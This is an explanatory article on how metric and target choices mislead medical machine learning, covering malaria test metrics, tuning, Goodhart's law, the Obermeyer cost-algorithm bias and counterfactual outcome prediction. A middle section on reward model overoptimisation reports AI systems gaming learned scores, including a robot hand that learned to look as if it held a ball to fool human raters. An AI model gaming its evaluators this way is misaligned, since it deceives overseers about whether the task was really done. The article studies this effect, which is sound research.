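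The numbers are more extreme in malaria diagnosis. A microlitre of blood holds about 5 million red cells, and a useful test must detect an infection of 100 parasites per microlitre, which is one infected cell among 50,000. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022) point out in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* that, at that level, a program can have an AUROC of 0.999 per cell and still raise 50 false alarms for every parasite. Developers can also raise the AUROC without reducing the number of false alarms, by counting easy objects, such as every dark blob on the slide, as non-parasites.

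Sensitivity has a similar problem, because heavily infected patients contribute most of the parasites. The same paper describes four infected patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. A program that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has a sensitivity of 98% per parasite and 25% per patient. The researchers consider this example realistic because slides vary so much.

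### Two experiments on tuning

These examples concern how developers report a model's performance. Delahunt and colleagues asked in *Beyond validation loss* whether tuning on the wrong metric also produces a worse model.

Their first experiment used a device that diagnoses *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by filming fresh blood and looking for movement. Health workers would use it during mass drug campaigns to find heavily infected people, who should not get the drug. If the blood has clotted, the worms can't move and the device may miss them, so the researchers built a second model to detect clotting. This model takes one frame from each of seven videos per patient and scores each frame with a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes. The patient's result is the *N*th of the seven scores, where *N* is one of the hyperparameters.

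The researchers ran an automatic hyperparameter search twice, changing only the metric it maximised. One search used AUROC over frames, as the model's training would suggest, and the other used AUROC over patients. The best models from the two searches did about equally well on frames, but the one from the patient-guided search did much better on patients. During the frame-guided search, settings that improved AUROC over frames did not tend to improve AUROC over patients.

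The size of this benefit is uncertain. The paper plots the AUROCs but doesn't give their values or the number of patients. The researchers also compared the two winners on the same cross-validation folds that had guided the searches. The patient-guided search picked the settings with the highest AUROC over those patients, so it was bound to look good on them, and some of its lead may be luck. The lack of correlation is better evidence because it involves every setting the search tried, though a small number of patients would also make a correlation harder to detect.

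The second experiment was about when to stop training. A neural network trains over many passes through its data, called epochs. Developers usually keep the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, because a rising loss suggests that the network has started to memorise its examples. Delahunt and colleagues trained a network for 40 epochs to tell twins from single fetuses in ultrasound videos from Zambia and the United States. The project required a specificity of at least 90%, so they also calculated several measures that reflect this requirement.

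| Measure on the validation set | Best epoch |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | 22 |
| AUROC | About 20, then flat |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29, then mostly level |
| Distance between the two groups' average scores, relative to their spread | 35 |
| AUROC restricted to specificities above 90% | 39 |

The restricted AUROC excludes every cut-off that would flag more than 10% of single pregnancies. This can reverse which of two models scores higher. In the paper's illustration, a model with an overall AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82 in the restricted range, while one with an overall AUROC of 0.96 scores 0.77.

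Early twin pregnancies may explain why the validation loss was lower at epoch 22 than at epoch 35. Twins are very hard to recognise before about 80 days of pregnancy. The network from epoch 35 gave these early twins very low scores but separated the other pregnancies better than the network from epoch 22 did. A twin pregnancy with a predicted probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the log loss, compared with 1.6 at a probability of 20%. A few early twins can therefore raise the average loss while the network gets better at the specificity the clinic needs. A clinic that scans many women before 80 days might still prefer the network from epoch 22.

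Again there was no separate test set, and the published curves come from one of five folds, although the researchers say the others behaved similarly. A gradual improvement over more than ten epochs is less likely to be luck than a single high point. But all the measures use the same patients' scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Delahunt and colleagues recommend training on objects rather than patients, for three reasons. There are far fewer patients than objects, sometimes by a factor of thousands, so a loss over patients is coarse. A network also learns to recognise a parasite more easily than an infected patient. And clinicians may want to see the objects behind a diagnosis. The researchers recommend using the patient-level metric for choices that don't need gradients, such as hyperparameters and when to stop training.

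### When the training loss should not matter

In theory, developers shouldn't need to tailor a model to a particular ratio of harm to benefit. A model that gave every patient's true probability would be optimal for every ratio, since each hospital could apply its own threshold *p*.

The log loss is proper, meaning that its average is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the average log loss is 0.611 if the model predicts 30%, 0.639 if it predicts 20% and 0.632 if it predicts 40%. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the log loss therefore leads to the true probabilities.

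Not every training loss has this property. Finding the model with the fewest errors is often computationally infeasible, so developers minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how much this substitution can cost. They proved that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any model could reach, and ψ is a function that depends on the loss. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, ψ(*x*) = *x*. A model within 0.01 of the lowest possible hinge loss therefore makes at most 1 percentage point more errors than the best possible classifier. For a squared version of the hinge loss, ψ(*x*) = *x*², and the same 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 10 points of the best.

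The guarantee is useful only if the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that whenever a patient's true probability isn't exactly 50%, a score on the wrong side of the boundary has a higher average loss than the best score. Most common losses qualify, and as their excess loss falls to zero, so does the excess error rate.

But a low error rate is a narrow goal, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The hinge loss has the strongest guarantee of these examples, but the score that minimises it is 1 for every patient whose risk is above 50% and −1 for every patient whose risk is below. A patient at 51% gets the same score as one at 99%, so a hospital with a threshold of 10% can't use the scores, however much data the developers had. The exponential loss, used in AdaBoost, has a weaker guarantee, but its best score is half the logarithm of the odds, which can be converted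 back to a probability. The clotting model was a support vector machine, which is trained with the hinge loss, so the argument from true probabilities didn't apply to it.

The twin detector used a proper loss (with the two classes reweighted), so the loss was not the source of its difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues separate three sources of error: too little data, too limited a set of models, and the surrogate itself. They isolate the surrogate by assuming unlimited data and allowing every possible function as a model, conditions that real developers don't have.

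When the set of models is limited, minimizing a surrogate loss can produce a very poor classifier. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) considers linear classifiers, which weight each input and add up the results. For any nonnegative surrogate loss, there are data for which the linear model with the lowest loss points in a direction almost unrelated to that of the best classifier, even though the best classifier is also linear. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often ordinary medical data look like that. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives guarantees for specific kinds of model, such as linear models or networks with one hidden layer. Developers can use these guarantees to compare losses for the kind of model they use.

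For large neural networks, which can fit almost anything, the shortage of data is usually the bigger problem. Because of it, the researchers building the twin detector had to choose between errors on early twins and on single pregnancies. If they had had enough ultrasound videos for the model to learn the true probabilities, its predictions at epochs 22 and 39 would have differed little.

Even perfect probabilities for individual objects may not be enough to diagnose a patient. Suppose a slide has 200 suspicious spots, each with a true 1% probability of being a parasite. If the spots are independent, the probability that the patient is infected is 87%. If they all look suspicious for the same reason, so that either all or none are parasites, the probability is 1%. The probability for each spot is correct in both cases, so reducing the loss per spot further would not distinguish them.

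### Picking the best of many

Tuning involves trying many candidates and keeping the one with the best score. That makes the winning score misleading even if nobody has made a mistake. Write each candidate's score as

score = goal value + error

where the goal value is how well the candidate would do on the goal metric, and the error is everything else that affects the score. If the two vary independently across candidates and both follow a normal distribution, then on average

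true gain = observed gain × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

with both gains measured from the average candidate. The fraction is the slope of the line that predicts value from score. That slope is the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the value, the covariance is just var(value) and the variance of the score is the sum in the denominator.

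Suppose the goal values have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors have one of 2 points. The variances are 1 and 4, so the goal values account for one fifth of the variance in the scores. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore on average 5.6 points above the mean, but its goal value is only about 1.1 points above the mean.

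| Candidates tried | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

A longer search still finds better models here, but the exaggeration grows by more points than the true gain does.

The error has two parts that need different remedies. Sampling error arises because the validation set includes only some patients, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients. Metric mismatch remains however many patients developers add. Suppose that sampling accounts for 3 of the 4 units of error variance and mismatch for 1. With four times as many validation patients, the top-scoring of 100 candidates would be 1.5 points better than average instead of 1.1. With unlimited patients, it would be 1.8 points better, or 2.5 if the metric also matched the goal exactly.

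A fresh test set removes only part of the exaggeration. If the developers test their winner on new patients with the same metric, its lead will fall on average from 5.6 points to 2.2, because the lucky draw of validation patients doesn't repeat. The true lead is only 1.1 points. Comparing validation and test scores can reveal sampling error, but not a mismatch between the metric and the goal, because both scores use the same metric.

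Boyd, Brown and colleagues (2024) encountered both problems in *Hyperparameter selection for dataset-constrained semantic segmentation*. They trained 658 versions of a network that outlines organs on CT scans, using a public dataset of 20 patients. They call this an "effective dataset" of 13,160 patients (658 × 20), but reusing the same patients doesn't reduce sampling error. The metrics looked excellent, with an accuracy of 96.8% and a precision of 95.1%, but the outlines looked worse than that when the researchers inspected them. Scoring more scans with the same metrics would not have revealed this discrepancy.

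By the same calculation, tuning on a metric tailored to the goal can produce a worse model, because such a metric often rests on fewer observations, such as patients instead of frames, or only the cut-offs above 90% specificity. Suppose a convenient metric has a mismatch variance of 1 and a sampling variance of 0.5, while a perfectly matched one has a sampling variance of 3. With 100 candidates, tuning on the convenient metric gives a model 1.6 points better than average, and tuning on the matched one gives a model only 1.3 points better. With ten times as many patients, the gains are 1.8 points for the convenient metric and 2.2 for the matched one. A team with a few dozen patients might therefore do better to tune on the convenient metric and then check the best few models on the matched one.

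### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. The best-known version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are too vague to predict when or how a measure will fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

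*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the calculation above, where selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers problems in the theory of intelligent agents, still rates it the easiest form to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by shrinking each score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. If all candidates have the same error variance, this lowers the winner's estimated value but doesn't change which candidate wins. It can change the winner if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if goal values vary by 1 point, a score 4 points above average with an error of 2 points shrinks to 0.8 points above average, while a score 2 points above average with an error of 1 point shrinks only to 1.0.

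*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design limit but read too low in stronger winds, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage. The assumed relationship may also have always been wrong, but by too little to notice in the usual range.

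*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the metric. Pupils who practise test-taking get higher marks, but the marks then measure their knowledge less well. Adding easy objects to a malaria test set similarly changes the AUROC without changing the diagnosis.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people who have their own goals. According to a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras for the money. Similarly, if a company knows that hospitals buy whichever alarm has the highest AUROC, it has a reason to test its product on patients who are easy to classify.

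The harm from selection depends largely on how big the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. With normally distributed errors the effect is weak. A high score overstates the goal value, but a higher score is still better on average. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large goal values, a higher score among the top candidates goes with a lower goal value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal value.

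A simple case shows how a longer search could make the result of tuning worse. Suppose the scores are perfect, except that 1% of candidates have a bug, such as test patients leaking into the training data, that adds 10 to 100 points. The top scorer among 10 candidates is then actually 1.4 points better than a typical one, on average. Among 100, it is only 0.9 points better, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has the bug and wins. Among 1,000, a buggy candidate almost certainly wins, and it is no better than average. Better statistics won't help much, but someone who asks why the winner is so far ahead may find the bug.

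### Over-optimising a learned score

A hyperparameter search might try a few hundred candidates. Developers of language models optimise much harder, because they adjust billions of parameters to raise a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

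Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this tuning continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling to raise the scores that the smaller models gave to a language model's answers. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

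With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score that the researchers were optimising went on rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

gold gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores.

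Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, since under the normal model a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in all the examples a reward model learned from, it may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and large, rare errors could also produce a fall.

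Later research has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but by less each time. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also implies diminishing benefits. If developers cover the same distance in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score improves in proportion to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

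The effect of the language model's own size is less clear. Gao and colleagues saw little difference in over-optimisation, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they compared only two sizes. It also cites a study of methods that don't use a separate reward model, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as a choice among normally distributed candidates using noisy comparisons, much like the calculation for 100 candidates. They prove that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

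√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developers allow. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation has no more information to work with. In their experiments, *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises √log *M* by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak gold scores very well, with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but plain log *M* fitted almost equally well at 0.990. Because Aouad and colleagues analysed the peaks, their law describes how much developers can gain, not how steeply the gold score falls afterwards.

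The judge with the higher accuracy can be the worse one to train a model with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges to compare short stories, then used the judges to train language models to write them. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher gold rating. Accuracy could also mislead between versions of the same judge. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with an accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

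A fixed set of stories doesn't include those a writer learns to produce once it is optimising for the judge. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, slightly below the 542 that a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached by that point. But several other writers reached their highest rating at or near the end of training. The largest writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked much earlier than the smaller ones, which doesn't fit easily with the weak effect of size that Gao and colleagues found.

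The gold judge in this experiment was itself a stand-in. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time on new pairs of human-written stories. It also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the writers trained by verdict-only judges in 42, or about half. In one of the settings where those writers had clearly won on gold rating, 94% of their stories began with the same line.

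Human judgements also have weaknesses, which Gao and colleagues name as the main thing their experiment leaves out. They give the example of a robot hand that researchers trained on human feedback to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to look to the people watching as if it was holding the ball.

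## What goes wrong when the predicted outcome stands in for the patient's need?

The robot hand earned good ratings without holding the ball because people could judge only what they saw. Medical records can mislead in a similar way, because they show what doctors did, what the care cost and what happened next, while clinicians may want to know how ill a patient is or whom a treatment would help. A model that predicts its target variable perfectly can therefore still pick the wrong patients.

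### Choosing patients by their future costs

The best-known example comes from the United States, where health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital.

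The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Cost was a reasonable outcome to predict because sicker people usually receive more care, insurers already have the figures, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

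The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured. They measured need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and using tests that show how severe the common ones are, such as blood pressure and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar).

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

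The cause was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own biases. The algorithm correctly predicted that less money would be spent on Black patients' care, and the hospital treated the lower figure as a sign of better health.

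### Why accuracy on cost hid the fault

Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs, which it was built to predict, would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, and the predictions were about equally well calibrated for both groups at every score level. Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients were sicker overall and so had higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540).

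Improving the cost predictions would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200. A crude model might sometimes rank the $8,200 patient first, but a model that predicted cost perfectly would always rank that patient lower.

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

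| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. It barely changed the group's share of avoidable costs, so even a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost little by switching.

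The study's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. To do this they used each patient's actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction. The simulation therefore shows how large the gap was, but the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

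Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The count of chronic conditions also has weaknesses. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that hospitals record diagnosis codes mainly for billing and that the codes may be wrong. Patients who rarely see a doctor may also have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the study found. The test results are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

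### What has happened since

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer about their findings. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the company as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. The researchers then worked with the company on a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

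New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same problem in a nationally representative survey. Among people in the top tenth for medical spending, Black patients were in worse health than white patients, and models trained to predict high spending reproduced the difference.

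A 2024 federal rule bars health-care providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. But KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in 2026. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The cost algorithm did this kind of harm, since it didn't use race.

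Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the hospital's data in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. They found that high cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of the low-need patients outside the programme and 64% of those inside it. A likely reason is that nurses watch enrolled patients more closely, which leads to more care and higher bills. Cost, the target variable, thus depends partly on the enrolment decision that the algorithm is supposed to guide.

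### Outcomes depend on the treatment patients received

Replacing cost with a measure of health doesn't remove the last difficulty. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that this difficulty affects medical prediction generally, even when the records contain no mistakes.

Developers usually call a model accurate if its predictions match the labels in a reliable dataset. But a patient's recorded outcome depends on both the illness and the care, and doctors choose the care according to the patient. A model that predicts recorded outcomes well must therefore learn, in part, how doctors treat different kinds of patients.

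A doctor deciding on treatment needs to separate the two influences, so the useful prediction is how patients would fare if they all received the same care, or none. This is a counterfactual target, an outcome under conditions that may never have occurred. Tal uses "target specification bias" for the mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and the outcome the labels record. Developers who ignore this mismatch will overestimate how accurate the model is for the decision at hand.

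Tal's main example dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues were building models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Their neural network predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.86. A second method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that this was probably because they knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have sent home patients with asthma, who needed that treatment.

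A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 people have pneumonia, and intensive care prevents four out of five deaths.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Risk of death with ordinary care | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 6% | 2% |
| Patients sent to intensive care | 950 | 900 |
| Recorded deaths | 72 | 828 |
| Recorded death rate | 7.2% | 9.2% |

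A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma, and which learns the recorded rates exactly, will predict a 7.2% risk of death for patients with asthma and 9.2% for those without. It is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital then gives its 1,850 intensive care places to the patients with the highest predicted risk, all the places go to people without asthma. Deaths among them fall from 828 to 752, but deaths among people with asthma rise from 72 to 300. In total, 152 more people die, although the hospital provides the same amount of care.

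The better the treatment works, the more misleading the records become. If intensive care had no effect, the recorded rates would be 30% and 10%, and the model would rank the two groups correctly.

More records from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because its doctors would keep treating asthma patients the same way. Another metric wouldn't help either, since it would be calculated from the same deaths. In Caruana's case, people found the error because one method produced readable rules, and doctors knew enough about asthma to explain the rule about it.

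Tal takes the remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms, calculate what the frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly say which conditions they want to hold equal, estimate how far real care departs from them, and report accuracy with a margin for what they don't know. This is harder in a hospital, because doctors can't withhold intensive care from people with asthma to measure how many would die without it.

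Tal argues that users of machine learning have a purpose in mind, and that matching the labels is only a means to it. This is a reply to the objection that machine learning is only meant to find patterns in the world as it is. The reply is convincing for treatment decisions, but some users do want to know what will happen under present care. A manager planning next month's intensive care beds, for example, needs to know how many patients doctors will send there, so the recorded pattern is the right one to predict.

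Even the correct counterfactual risk may not show which patients would benefit most from care. A patient who has a 60% risk of death and whom no treatment can help has less to gain from intensive care than one whose risk would fall from 30% to 6%. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care programmes assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Where that assumption is false, need is a poor stand-in for benefit.

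### Does the target measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept, or "construct", it is supposed to represent. Next year's cost has poor construct validity as a measure of medical need.

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, turn this idea into two checks on a target variable. Developers first spell out what the model should predict. They then specify how the labels should be produced, for instance whether a specialist, a general practitioner or a laboratory test should decide, and whether past decisions are good enough. The answers describe an ideal target, which developers can compare with the one in their data. A deterioration alarm that counts planned transfers to intensive care as deterioration would fail the first check. The study of the cost algorithm suggests another check, which is to see whether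 patients with equal scores also match on other measures of the same concept.

Kernahan and colleagues wanted to know why developers keep building tools whose targets fail such checks. They searched two databases for articles from January 2023 to June 2024 about clinical decision tools that use free text from health records. They found 72 articles and kept ten after removing duplicates and screening the rest. For each, they worked out the ideal target from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the actual target. Three articles had a clear mismatch.

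- Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists faster and in line with the hospital's official criteria. Their labels were past decisions, which often didn't follow those criteria.
- De Hond and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect depression earlier in cancer patients, because doctors often miss it. Their labels came from the diagnoses that doctors had made.
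- Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to match patients with low back pain to the best treatment. Their data showed which treatment each patient was referred for, but not whether it worked.

With such a target, the depression tool can score worse for finding patients whom doctors missed. Suppose 100 patients are depressed and doctors have diagnosed 60 of them. A model that flags only those 60 has a positive predictive value of 100%, while one that flags all 100 scores 60%, because the other 40 have no recorded diagnosis and count as false alarms.

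All three teams discussed the problem in their articles. Getting suitable labels would have taken too much time or money, so they used the data they had and emphasised other goals. Two teams had wanted to make decisions better and faster, and could still make them faster. Fudickar and colleagues could still test whether adding text from referral letters improved predictions, because that comparison requires only that the target stays the same. Each article also made a research contribution that didn't depend on helping patients.

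The articles' summaries made these limits hard to see. Fudickar and colleagues' abstract refers to "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which the model couldn't do. The other two summaries were accurate but left out important context. De Hond and colleagues, for example, wrote that their model identified patients at risk of depression, without adding that it had learned only from diagnosed cases.

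As Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge, three out of ten is not an estimate of how common the problem is. The sample is small and covers one kind of tool. The researchers also had to rely on what each article disclosed, so a team that openly discussed its labels was more likely to be among the three, and the other seven may have undisclosed problems.

The shift in goals has some merit, since a tool that copies reasonable decisions more quickly can save specialists' time, and other researchers can learn from a model that isn't ready for patients. But Kernahan and colleagues found that none of the teams discussed whether faster decisions were worthwhile if they were no better. Automating old decisions can also make them harder to improve. Kernahan and colleagues recommend funding suitable datasets, reporting clinical value separately from scientific value, and deciding before a project starts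 what result would end it.

### A more direct target, or several at once

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes concepts that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that people could measure but usually don't, such as health needs, which would require a detailed assessment. When a concept can be measured, the simplest remedy is to collect better labels, but the new measure may not be equally good for everyone. For example, a count of diagnoses may favour people who see doctors often, just as cost does.

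Choosing the new target is also a judgement about what the programme is for. Obermeyer says in an article in the AI Incident Database that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and the hard part is deciding which variable to use.

Combining several targets makes sense when no single one covers the goal, or when an organisation cares about both health and money. How patients rank then depends on the weights. Suppose one patient is 1.0 standard deviation above average in illness and 0.4 above average in cost, while another is 0.7 above average in both. With equal weights they tie at 0.7. Giving illness more weight than cost puts the first patient ahead, and giving it less puts the second ahead. Data can't determine the right weights, because they depend on how much the organisation values each aim.

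The 84% reduction from the combined target needs some caution for the same reason. The researchers measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions, and the new target included a prediction of health, so an improvement on that measure was to be expected. The result shows that a company can greatly reduce this gap without rebuilding its model, but not whether the patients chosen by the new target benefit more from the programme.

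### Estimating the risk without treatment

No better label exists for the pneumonia patients, since nobody can record how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Causal modelling is an attempt to estimate this from similar untreated patients. In the example, 50 people with asthma received ordinary care. If 15 of them died, the estimated risk of death without treatment is 30%, which is correct.

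This works only under certain assumptions. One is ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded features, the doctors' choice of treatment was unrelated to the patients' risk. If doctors kept those 50 patients out of intensive care because their asthma was mild, and the records don't mention severity, perhaps only 5 of them would have died. The estimate would then be 10%, and asthma would seem harmless. The records alone can't show whether ignorability holds.

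Another assumption, positivity, is that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. If doctors had sent all 1,000 people with asthma to intensive care, there would be no patients from whom to estimate the risk without it. Even with 50 such patients, the estimate is imprecise, because 15 deaths out of 50 are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

Guerdan and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which the recorded outcome is also unreliable. Their model links the two risks for each treatment:

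recorded risk = (1 − miss rate) × true risk + false-positive rate × (1 − true risk)

Suppose that among untreated patients, doctors fail to record 40% of heart attacks and wrongly record one for 5% of those who didn't have one. A true risk of 30% then appears in the records as 21.5%. Reversing the calculation recovers the 30%, but only if the error rates are right. Someone who assumed doctors fail to record only 20% of heart attacks would get 22%. The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for all patients who receive a given treatment, which is doubtful where some groups are diagnosed later than others.

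Developers who don't know the error rates can estimate them using outside knowledge, such as the overall frequency of undiagnosed heart attacks or a group of patients known to have no risk. To test the method, Guerdan and colleagues simulated 60,000 patients, so they knew what would happen to each one without treatment. They then tried five combinations of recording errors.

| What the model corrected | Accuracy for untreated outcomes |
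|---|---|
| Nothing | 47–56% |
| Recording errors only | 60–62% |
| Effects of treatment only | 51–75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Both, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Nothing to correct (true outcomes available) | 77% |

Correcting both problems worked well when the researchers supplied the true error rates. When the method had to estimate them, correcting only for treatment was better in two of the five settings, by 2 and 8 percentage points. The simulated data met all the method's assumptions, which real records seldom do. Causal modelling is therefore most useful when a hospital has good outside evidence on both the recording errors and the reasons for treatment, or can use data from a randomised trial.

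### When an imperfect target is good enough

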